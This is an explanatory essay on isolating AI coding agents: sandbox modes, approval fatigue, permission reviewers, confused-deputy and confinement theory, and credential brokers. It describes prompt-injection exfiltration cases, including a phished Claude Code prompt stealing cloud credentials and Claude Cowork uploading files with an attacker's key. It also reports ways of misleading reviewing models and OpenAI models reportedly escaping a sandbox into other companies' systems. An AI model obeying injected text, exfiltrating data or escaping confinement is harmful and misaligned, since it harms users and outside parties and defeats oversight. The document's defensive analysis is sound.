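Codex combines a sandbox mode, which sets the boundary, with an approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask to cross it. OpenAI lists three common options for each.

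| Setting | Option | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | read-only | Codex can inspect files, but needs approval to edit them or run commands |
| Sandbox mode | workspace-write | Codex can also edit files in the project and run routine local commands |
| Sandbox mode | danger-full-access | No sandbox limits |
| Approval policy | untrusted | Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set |
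| Approval policy | on-request | Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox |
| Approval policy | never | Codex doesn't ask |

The usual choice for local work is workspace-write with on-request approvals and the network off. "Full access" combines danger-full-access with never asking.

The usual settings fit most coding work. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex's use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, often for an ordinary network request or a simple Python script.

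For the repair job, Codex can run the test, find that the library is missing and ask to install it. The developer can then weigh a concrete reason that nobody could have written into a policy beforehand. But an approved command may run entirely outside the sandbox. The package's installation script would then have all the developer's rights, including access to the SSH key, even though it needed only to reach the registry.

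Codex allows narrower exceptions if someone configures them. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a proxy that lets agents used by the company's staff reach expected domains and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Command rules let the agents do a few harmless things outside the sandbox, such as viewing proposed code changes. Users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, but administrators have ruled out full access.

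### How people answer the requests

Claude Code started with a much tighter boundary than Codex's. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing, running a shell command or using the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, as users became less attentive to the prompts. It then added the sandbox, where most commands run without approval, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

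Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97%, compared with the earlier 93%. Yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do read some of what they're asked to approve. A plan describes the whole job in terms the user cares about, while a permission prompt may be one of dozens that day and show only a line of shell code.

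Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so real developers may be more careful. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout the session. Asking for exceptions seems to work only if the boundary already permits nearly everything the job needs, so that requests are rare.

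Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Supervising this way saves time and may catch an agent that has gone off course, but it can't undo an upload that finished before the user noticed.

### Changing the rules during the run

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock, released as open source in 2026, for agents whose needs change from one step to the next. It decides each request at the earliest point where a sound decision is possible. If that point comes before the command starts, Sandlock puts the decision into fixed kernel rules. Landlock restricts which folders the command can read or write, which TCP ports it can use, and some communication between processes. Seccomp blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover.

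Sandlock sends the remaining decisions to a supervisor outside the sandbox through seccomp's user notification. The supervisor checks network destinations, counts processes and tracks memory use. It looks up each permitted host's address once, at the start, so a later change to the address records can't redirect the agent. If no layer can decide a request safely, Sandlock refuses it.

An agent's developer can also write a callback, a function that the supervisor runs when certain events occur. Suppose one script installs the library and then runs the tests:

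1. The sandbox starts with the registry on its list of permitted hosts, and the installer downloads the package.
2. The script asks the kernel to start the test runner. The supervisor pauses this call and passes the program's arguments to the callback.
3. The callback recognises the test runner and removes all network access.
4. The supervisor lets the call continue, and the tests run offline in the same sandbox.

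In step 2, the supervisor freezes every process and thread that shares the memory before it reads the arguments, to prevent a race. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call.

Recognising a program by its name isn't secure, since hostile code can use another name. Wang and Zheng therefore treat the name only as a signal that a new phase has begun. If the callback misses the signal, the tests keep their initial registry access but gain no other access.

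The callback can tighten the rules but not loosen them. In the repair job, the agent runs the test before it knows that it needs the network, so the agent's software has to start the installation in a new sandbox with wider rules. Fast startup makes this practical. At the startup times Wang and Zheng report, an agent that runs 30 commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, waits 0.2 seconds of each minute with Sandlock and 9 seconds with Docker.

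### Separate stages and reversible writes

Sandlock can also divide a job into stages with different rights, with pipes carrying output from one stage to the next. For example, one stage can read private data without network access, while another has network access but can't open the private files. This helps against prompt injection, which is most dangerous when the same process can read untrusted text, open private data and contact the outside world. If an attacker's text takes over one stage, the attacker gets only that stage's rights.

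The pipe remains a weak point because Sandlock doesn't check what passes through it. A compromised stage can send misleading data to the next one, or private data to a stage that has network access. The developer also has to find a sensible way to divide the job into stages, and some jobs are hard to divide. For example, an agent that answers customers' emails may need to read private records, read a stranger's message and send a reply.

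OpenAI uses a simpler division in the cloud version of Codex. A setup phase with network access installs the specified dependencies before the agent starts. This works well for a known project, but not when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another library.

Sandlock can postpone the decision about file writes until the command has finished. It redirects writes to a separate folder, and the agent's software can then inspect them and either apply or discard them. A developer can let an unfamiliar installer write freely and look at the result before accepting it. Network traffic has no equivalent, because nobody can take back data that has reached an outside server.

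Wang and Zheng leave four dangers out of scope: flaws in the host's kernel, side channels, local attackers who already have special privileges, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. They recommend a microVM for running hostile code from several customers on one machine. Sandlock's memory limit is meant more for buggy programs than for determined attackers, who may be able to use memory it doesn't count.

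The evidence for Sandlock is thin. The paper calls its evaluation preliminary, and Wang's company, Multikernel Technologies, publishes the software. All ten checks in the paper, such as reading a forbidden file and contacting an unlisted host, gave the right result. They show that the rules work in ordinary use, but none was a serious attempt to break out. The paper describes timing tests only for Sandlock, Docker and an unconfined program, so its startup times for bubblewrap (30 milliseconds) and gVisor (200 milliseconds) are best read as rough estimates. Python, make, Node and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders, but nobody has published a broad compatibility test like Tencent's for gVisor.

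Even if Sandlock works perfectly, somebody still has to write the callback and decide which commands may use the network.

### Policies written by a model

A language model could do that work. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) includes a prompt for turning a task description into a least-privilege policy that lists the permitted tools, trusted domains and necessary personal data. The paper gives no error rates for the prompt. Much of the original problem also remains, because a model can't infer the missing library from "fix the failing test" either.

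*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks permissions by experiment. Many repositories contain instructions for coding agents, and an attacker can plant a harmful one among them. Aletheia has a model translate the instructions into a list of permissions, then removes one permission at a time and runs the task with and without it. If both results pass the tests, the task didn't need the permission, and Aletheia marks the instructions as suspicious. It detected all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless sets of instructions. The method suits tasks that a team repeats often, because it needs a trusted environment, reliable tests and several runs before the agent starts real work.

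A model can instead judge actions as they come up. In Codex's Auto-review, a second agent approves or refuses requests to leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot, it approved 713 of 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and asked the user about the other three. Claude Code's auto mode has a model check most shell commands and other risky actions, whether or not they cross a sandbox boundary.

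*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts individual system calls through user notification and compares them with a fixed list of 60 permissions. A model judges any request that neither the list nor the model's earlier decisions cover. Its input is the task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason and the request. The model must be more certain that a request is safe when the request seems less necessary.

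*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tests a policy gate in front of a sandbox. Most of the error rates below come from the systems' own developers, and the tests differed between systems, so the rates can't be used to rank them.

| System | Harmful cases it missed | Harmless cases it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 17% of 52 real oversteps, 5.7% of 1,000 artificial leaks | 0.4% of 10,000 actions |
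| Codex Auto-review | 9.7% of artificial oversteps, 0.7% of artificial prompt injections | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% of 340 attacks | Part of 3.4% of tool calls, of which few failed |
| Policy gate and sandbox | 7.7% of 117 attempts to bypass the rules | 11.1% of 54 tasks |

The figures for auto mode come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The 17% represents about nine actions, so given sampling error alone, the true rate could be between roughly 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

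Consent is hard to judge when the request is vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 20% of the permitted ones. This second-hand account of a hard test is weak evidence about everyday use, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's diagnosis. A better model may not help much if the user never said what was allowed.

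The reviewing model can also be attacked. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and the output of its tools from this model, so that neither can lead it to a bad decision. AgentBouncer's model sees the agent's stated reason and, like Anthropic's, the user's request. Attacks that planted instructions in that request succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the other attacks. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which testers misled Auto-review, and they don't expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees.

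Wrong refusals do less damage when they block only part of a tool call. AgentBouncer wrongly refused something in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result. For example, if AgentBouncer blocks the user list, the command that lists files can't look up the owners' names, so it prints ID numbers instead. With the policy gate, the sandbox refused tasks that the gate had approved, because the gate permitted writes to a temporary folder that the sandbox kept closed. Anyone who combines a model's judgement with a fixed boundary has to keep the two consistent.

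### How much can be settled in advance?

AgentBouncer made about 28,000 decisions per task, 96.7% of them using its fixed list. Nearly all the rest came from stored decisions, and the model made fewer than eight. Most of an agent's requests to the kernel are therefore quite predictable, since every program loads the same kinds of libraries and reads the same kinds of system files.

The few remaining decisions include the ones the job depends on. When Joos and Pradel switched the model off and refused everything not on the list, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks solved fell from 72.9% to 8.2%. They conclude that a static policy can't serve open-ended work, but their list didn't let the agent write to the project, which any sensible policy for a coding agent would allow. Davidovich and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which a fixed policy reduced task success far less.

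A developer can safely block some actions before the job starts, such as writing to the photo folder or reading the SSH key when the task doesn't involve logging in to a server. Package downloads and requests to new domains are harder to predict, so a person or model may have to approve or refuse them during the run. If a model wrongly approves a download, the harm is limited as long as the approved command stays inside the sandbox.

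### The pressure to loosen

All of this assumes that people keep their sandboxes on. While developing SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 (38%) ran an agent in a sandbox, while seven had stopped and 35 had never tried. Of those who didn't use one, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the security wasn't worth the effort.

The survey was informal, and Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a startup community and a university course. A third of them worked in security, so sandboxes may be even rarer among other developers. Codex applies its sandbox automatically, so the question may also have missed a few of the 26 Codex users who had a sandbox without thinking of it as one.

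Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Several of these complaints arose because nobody predicted which permissions would be needed. For example, a test server needs a port that is closed, or a tool looks for a settings file that isn't there. Each problem has a proper fix, but users can also get rid of them all at once by turning the sandbox off.

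Users also remove protection without turning anything off. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is practically the same as allowing everything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

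OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom let every command that starts with "python" run outside the sandbox. OpenAI advises users to allow a specific command instead, such as the one that runs a project's tests. This is better, but the test command also runs whatever code the agent has just written into the tests.

Vendors can undo some of this loosening. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so the commands they covered go to the reviewing model again. The rules stay in the user's settings and take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

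## Why can an agent do harm without leaving its sandbox?

A policy lists what a program may do, and its author assumes that those actions are harmless. Request 5 in the repair job breaks that assumption by sending data to a stranger's account on an approved host. Long before there were agents, computer scientists described how a program can misuse rights it legitimately holds and pass on data it is allowed to read.

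### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler could write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

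The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the directory it was installed in, and it couldn't specify which one it was using for a particular write. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, since some users had good reasons to send output to that directory and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

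Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. (Linux uses the same word for the separate powers of an administrator.) A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having access to that file.

An agent becomes a confused deputy when injected text leads it to use its permissions for an attacker. As *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) likewise treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority.

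Agents are harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model receives the user's request, a README file and the output of its tools as one sequence of text. According to Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), a model can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Capabilities would still limit what the agent can access, but the model chooses which ones to use, and an attacker's text can influence that choice.

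### Data that a program may read

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asked how a customer could let an untrusted service work on confidential data without it leaking the data to the service's owner. Access control alone can't prevent this, because the service needs the data. A service that does its job badly leaves evidence in its results, but Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves none. Anthropic has similarly found that after a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

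Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds:

- storage that an outsider can read, such as a shared file;
- legitimate channels, such as the bill that the service's owner receives;
- covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed.

A sandbox's file and network rules mostly target the first kind, while request 5 uses the second. A service could encode data in its bill, and Lampson thought that restricting the bill's format could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not easily to zero. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson considered it "quite impractical". The alternative was masking, a rule under which the customer determines everything the program puts into a legitimate or covert channel.

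### Operations without purposes

An agent's commands read files, connect to an approved host and send bytes both when it installs a package and when it uploads the project to a stranger's account. Kernel rules can check the process, the file, the port and sometimes the destination, but the kernel has no record of what the user wanted done.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it. The company may permit both the vendor and the amount, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract. The payment could pass every check and still leave the company with a commitment it never agreed to.

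Adding finer rules doesn't fully solve this. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a monitor that knows much more than a kernel does. It checks who is acting, the declared purpose, the kind of data, the operation, the destination, and whether the user has cancelled the task. They then proved a limit on every monitor of this type:

1. Suppose the monitor permits a harmless message to a destination that an attacker can observe.
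2. The monitor's decision doesn't depend on the content or length of the message.
3. It therefore also permits a message that is identical in every respect it checks but contains a secret.
4. The attacker reads the secret at the destination.

The proof shows that permissions can't catch every case like request 5, however detailed they are. Either a monitor has to examine the content, or somebody has to make sure that no attacker can observe the destination.

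Tran-Truong and colleagues also ran simulated office workflows. Data leaked in 73% of the attacked runs without protection, and in 20% with either DelegateGuard or a simple list of approved destinations. The remaining leaks all went through a code review comment, an approved destination that outsiders could read. In other tests, DelegateGuard blocked all ten attempts to continue a cancelled task or send the wrong kind of data to an approved destination, while the list permitted all ten.

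A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak, but only 20% of the legitimate tasks finished, because most of them required sending confidential text to the user or an internal system. The filter was also given the exact marker to search for, which is an unrealistic advantage.

### Two cases at Anthropic

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud login file and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

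Anthropic's model-level defences depend on what the user intends, and here the request came from the user. The company thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The result comes from a single prompt, so it isn't a general failure rate, but it shows how little the model's judgement helps when a user has been deceived into making the request.

Newer models may resist other attacks much better. Willison reports that in August Anthropic published a test by an outside firm in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Those attempts placed instructions in material the agent read, so they don't cover the phishing case. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could catch an ordinary-looking instruction to run a package that turns out to be malicious.

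The phishing attack combined a request like number 2 with one like number 4. A sandbox could have stopped it with either a file rule protecting the login file or a network rule blocking the unknown address.

The second case is more troubling because the sandbox enforced its policy correctly. It involved Claude Cowork, which runs in a virtual machine, the strongest isolation used in Anthropic's three main agent products. The security firm Prompt Armor found the problem, and Willison wrote about it on 14 January 2026. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which was on the approved list.

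Anthropic couldn't remove the address because Cowork needs it to reach the model. A stronger virtual machine wouldn't have helped, since the attack didn't depend on a flaw in the existing one.

### What an approved domain grants

Anthropic now treats each entry on its list of allowed destinations as permission to use every function reachable there, rather than just as a safe destination. At its own address, those functions included uploading files to any Anthropic account. OpenAI gives companies similar advice about the tools they connect to agents, because approving a familiar service isn't the same as approving everything it can do.

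An ordinary list of allowed domains can let an agent send data out as well as download code. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset list of about 70 domains for the cloud version of Codex, including GitHub, GitLab and several package registries. Most are there so that agents can download code, but many also let anyone with an account publish. Anthropic's sandbox documentation warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data out.

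None of the isolation mechanisms can separate request 5 from a permitted download, because none of them knows which account will receive the data.

| Mechanism | What it can check when the data leaves |
|---|---|
| Seccomp | Whether the program asks for an internet socket |
| Landlock | The port number |
| Network namespace | Whether there is any route out besides the proxy |
| Seatbelt | Whether the connection goes to the proxy's port |
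| gVisor or a microVM | Packets whose contents are encrypted |
| Codex's firewall rules on Windows | Which local account runs the command |
| Proxy with a list of hosts | The host's name |

Even a proxy that decrypted the traffic would have to know which access key is the right one.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It intercepts requests to Anthropic's address and passes only those with the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, an attacker who gained full control of the guest system could presumably tamper with the proxy.

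The repair works because Anthropic both runs the service and issues the token. It wouldn't stop an agent from using the developer's own GitHub login to post private code in a public discussion, because the credential would be correct and the harm would come from what the agent did with it.

### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that adds passwords or access keys to approved requests, so the agent can use a service without holding its credentials. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends one for other companies' services. A secrets manager, which stores keys securely, doesn't keep them from the agent if it copies them into the sandbox when the agent starts. OpenAI's setup leaves one key readable to the agent's code, but that key can only connect a working environment to OpenAI's service.

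*Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found twelve access keys in a shell settings file. The remedy was a credential proxy in a separate container, so that the agent's container never held the keys.

A broker stops an agent from reading a key, but the agent may still get the broker to misuse it, which makes the broker another confused deputy. To limit this, *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) gives the agent only a placeholder for each secret, and a proxy inserts the real secret only if the host, the HTTP method and the start of the URL path all match a rule. For example, a key could work for reading a project's bug reports but not for publishing a new one on the same site.

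All 80 of Zhao's test attacks succeeded without protection, and none succeeded against Aegis OS. When Zhao switched off one component at a time, the attacks that component was meant to stop succeeded again. The evidence supports the design, but Zhao built the system and reported the tests, so an independent attacker might find attacks that work.

Brokers also can't protect data that the agent needs to work on. The repair agent has to read the source code to fix it, and the code itself may be what an attacker wants.

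### Filtering what a request does

OpenAI lets users of cloud Codex restrict internet access to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. These normally retrieve information, while methods such as POST and PUT send or change it. The restriction suits the repair job because downloading a package normally needs only GET, and most attempts to upload files to a stranger's account would fail. A task that includes publishing a package would need more methods allowed.

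Filtering requests by HTTP method reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them, because a program that composes the URL of a GET request can put data in it. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, can send information out.

Lampson's masking rule suggests a stricter approach, in which the agent doesn't compose addresses at all. Anthropic's tool for reading web pages comes close. According to Willison, it originally accepted addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and links found on pages it had already opened. After a researcher showed that those links could leak data, Anthropic stopped the tool from following them. An agent's shell is harder to restrict this way, because package installers and other programs build their own addresses.

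Filtering by method, path or account also requires decrypting the traffic, so the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read every secret that passes through it. Decryption therefore puts more code and more valuable data in the kind of component that failed in Cowork. For a developer whose agent only downloads public packages, a registry mirror that accepts no uploads may be simpler and safer.

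### Three things to keep apart

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them stops an attacker from using untrusted content to steal private data, and Willison thinks external communication is usually the easiest to restrict.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

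- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers harm that doesn't involve sending anything, such as deleting a database on an injected instruction. An email assistant could follow the rule by reading only trusted senders' messages, by having no private data, or by asking a person to check each message to an untrusted recipient. An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could research on the web first, then lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. Sandlock's separate stages also keep the properties apart.

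The repair agent normally has all three properties because it reads private source code, runs a package written by strangers and contacts a registry. Running the tests offline removes network access for that step, but installation still runs a stranger's script with network access, so private files and keys should be out of reach during installation.

The rule has gaps, some of which Meta acknowledges. It doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading it, as most testers did in Anthropic's coding study. A designer would also normally count the user's own message as trusted, but in the phishing case the employee had pasted in an attacker's text.

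Designers also have to account for every tool, including those outside the sandbox. An agent whose shell has no network access can still communicate externally if it has an email tool. Pirch and colleagues argue more generally that a sandbox works only if it controls all the relevant effects.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, mainly restricts outside communication. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that fixed rules limit browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says injected text can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users. Willison welcomes it but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

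### A limit on the damage

Isolation limits how much harm a permitted action can do, but it cannot check whether the action serves the user. OpenAI uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible with all controls in force. In the Cowork case, the attacker could take files from the folders shared with the virtual machine, but not from the rest of the disk. If the agent had run unconfined, the attacker could have used the hidden instructions to request any file the user could open.

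The user's choice of folder therefore determines much of what the agent could damage or expose. Sharing one project exposes much less than sharing all documents. Cowork can also mount a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletion.

The finer controls also depend on isolation. Both a proxy and the monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues built need a network policy that stops agents from opening direct connections.

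Once a credential leaks from the sandbox, only the permissions attached to it can limit the damage. For keys that a coding agent must be able to read, Willison recommends using accounts with strict spending limits and no access to live systems, so that a thief can do little with them.

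## Does isolation hold when the confined program looks for ways around it?

A sandbox limits damage only while its boundary holds. The third assumption behind these mechanisms is that getting past the boundary is rare and takes a lot of work, but agents may greatly reduce that work.

### Built for the wily hacker

The designers of these mechanisms allowed for confined programs that might misbehave, and several had skilled human attackers in mind. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications: Confining the Wily Hacker* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) describes Janus, an early sandbox for the document viewers and video players that web browsers started automatically. A downloaded document could take over the program that displayed it, so Janus's designers assumed that an outsider already controlled the viewer and required the sandbox to keep that outsider from harming the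 rest of the system.

Janus intercepted the viewer's system calls and blocked any that its rules did not explicitly allow. Goldberg and colleagues had considered fixing each viewer's flaws as they were discovered, but thought history showed that people could not keep up with the flaws in large programs. One viewer, ghostscript, had more than 60,000 lines of code, while Janus had about 2,100, few enough for outsiders to check.

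Google's engineers made the same assumption when they designed Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis describe a browser with two parts, one that deals with the operating system and a sandboxed rendering engine with few rights. They reported on the Chromium blog in 2008 that about 70% of the most serious browser vulnerabilities, those that let an attacker run any code, were in the rendering engine. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that an attacker can already run native code inside the sandboxed process. Arcangeli likewise wrote seccomp for running strangers' programs, and Landlock's design accounts for the possibility that a process contains a back door.

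So the third assumption is only that determined attackers are rare. Sandbox designers expected some, but few people can find a new kernel flaw, and those who can are expensive to hire and usually have better targets than one developer's laptop.

### Access rules and malware detection

An access rule allows or denies a request based only on the request itself, such as the process, file and operation involved. Malware detection tries to recognise harmful code or behaviour by comparing files with known samples or looking for suspicious activity. Companies often use both, but access rules transfer to agents much better.

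A Landlock ruleset blocks access to the SSH key whatever the reason for the request. Prasakis bases SideKernel's threat model on this property, treating the reason an agent turns hostile as "immaterial". The rule also doesn't require prior knowledge of the attack.

Detectors that look for known samples may miss commands an agent has just written. Detectors that monitor behaviour are hard to tune because a coding agent's normal work includes downloading scripts, reading hundreds of files and starting unfamiliar programs, all of which would be alarming from a word processor. A detector sensitive enough to catch a misbehaving agent will probably also interrupt many agents that are working as intended.

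The difference grows when an attacker can try repeatedly. Anthropic reports that in a prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt each one. The benchmark tests a model rather than a malware scanner, but any defence that makes occasional mistakes is likely to do worse against someone who can keep trying, whereas a correct file rule refuses a forbidden request however many times the program makes it.

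That is a reason to put access rules first. Detection is still useful because it may flag an unusual upload to an approved host, which the rules would permit.

### The record up to May 2026

The best public evidence that isolation also works for agents is Anthropic's May 2026 report that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor held while a proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed. Anthropic's explanation is that well-resourced attackers had been testing the standard components long before agents existed, whereas its own code was new. Claude Code's record fits this explanation. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. All three were in Anthropic's handling of project settings, not in the operating system's sandbox.

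This evidence is limited because it comes from one company describing its own products, and it wouldn't include an escape that nobody noticed. More importantly, the good record is only for models weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model, which the company had decided in April could do too much damage to release.

The argument for why isolation should hold is stronger than its track record. Repeated attempts help an agent only if there is a gap in the policy, such as a folder that nobody thought to protect, or in the code that enforces it. How well isolation holds therefore depends on how many gaps there are and how hard they are to find.

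### What a persistent agent changes

Ordinary programs respond to a refusal differently. Solaris, the system Janus ran on, let it return only one error code, which some programs treated as a signal to try again, so they repeated the forbidden call forever. Goldberg and colleagues had Janus kill any program after 100 consecutive refusals of the same call with the same arguments, on the assumption that it was stuck.

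An agent would rarely trigger Janus's limit on identical refusals, because it reads the error and tries something else. Most of the detours that Davidovich and colleagues saw were harmless, but an agent that keeps trying until it finds another copy of a file can also find a gap in the policy, and a kernel rule can't distinguish the two until the agent requests something forbidden. A limit on refusals of any kind would suit agents better. It would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work, so pausing the agent for a person to review is probably wiser than killing it.

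Agents also differ from human attackers in motive. A human attacker has to want something from the target, while an agent may treat a restriction as just another obstacle to finishing its task. Just Security reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models pursuing a narrow evaluation task escaped their sandbox and broke into other companies' systems, which OpenAI had never intended. Security planning often starts by asking who would want to break in, and a plan based on who might wish those companies harm would have missed this.

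Escape attempts that take little effort and need no malice would matter less if agents were poor at finding flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits tested a model specialised in cybersecurity in August 2026 and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such an agent. The result provides less evidence about a general coding agent in a stripped-down microVM, which has fewer emulated devices to attack. But it does mean that running an agent in a virtual machine isn't enough to assume it is contained, and general models tend to acquire the skills of specialised ones before long.

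### How fast AI finds kernel flaws

Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports to the Linux kernel's security list, on how their number has grown. Two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. Over the following year that rose to about ten a week, and all of the additional reports were worthless and AI-generated. From the start of 2026 the list received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

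The number of published fixes has risen too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains Linux's stable releases, charted how many vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE catalogue were fixed in each release. The average was around 500 per release from version 6.9 to 6.19 (TechSpot, 2026). According to Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, the number jumped to roughly 1,200 in version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 in 7.2. The magazine says people are finding more vulnerabilities, not creating more, and some may have been in the code for years.

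Not all of the nearly 2,000 vulnerabilities give a program a way out of a sandbox. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues explain in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) that the kernel's CVE team gives an entry to anything that fixes "a weakness or an unexpected result". Phoronix considers most of the new ones low priority, often in old or obscure drivers, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026).

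In *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Kroah-Hartman also plays down the flaws that had made the news by May, calling them very minor because few systems have "untrusted users" any more. That is a fair description of most laptops and servers. But if Pirch and colleagues are right that an agent's model is best treated as an untrusted user, such flaws matter again wherever a developer runs an agent.

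Duplicate reports may be the most worrying. In May 2026 Torvalds complained that the flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Different people were finding the same things with the same tools, often on the same day. If two researchers can find a flaw on the same day, an attacker or a capable agent using a similar model can presumably find it too. But if everyone keeps finding the same flaws, the number of easy ones may be limited, and each fix removes one for everyone.

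### How fast people fix them

Kernel developers typically write, review and merge a fix within hours or days of confirming a security flaw, according to Przymus and colleagues. Finding a flaw usually takes much longer. It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* describes an analysis of about 125,000 records, in which the average kernel bug took 2.1 years to find and the oldest took 20.7 years. The data run to January 2026, so they mostly cover the years before people used AI to look for kernel bugs.

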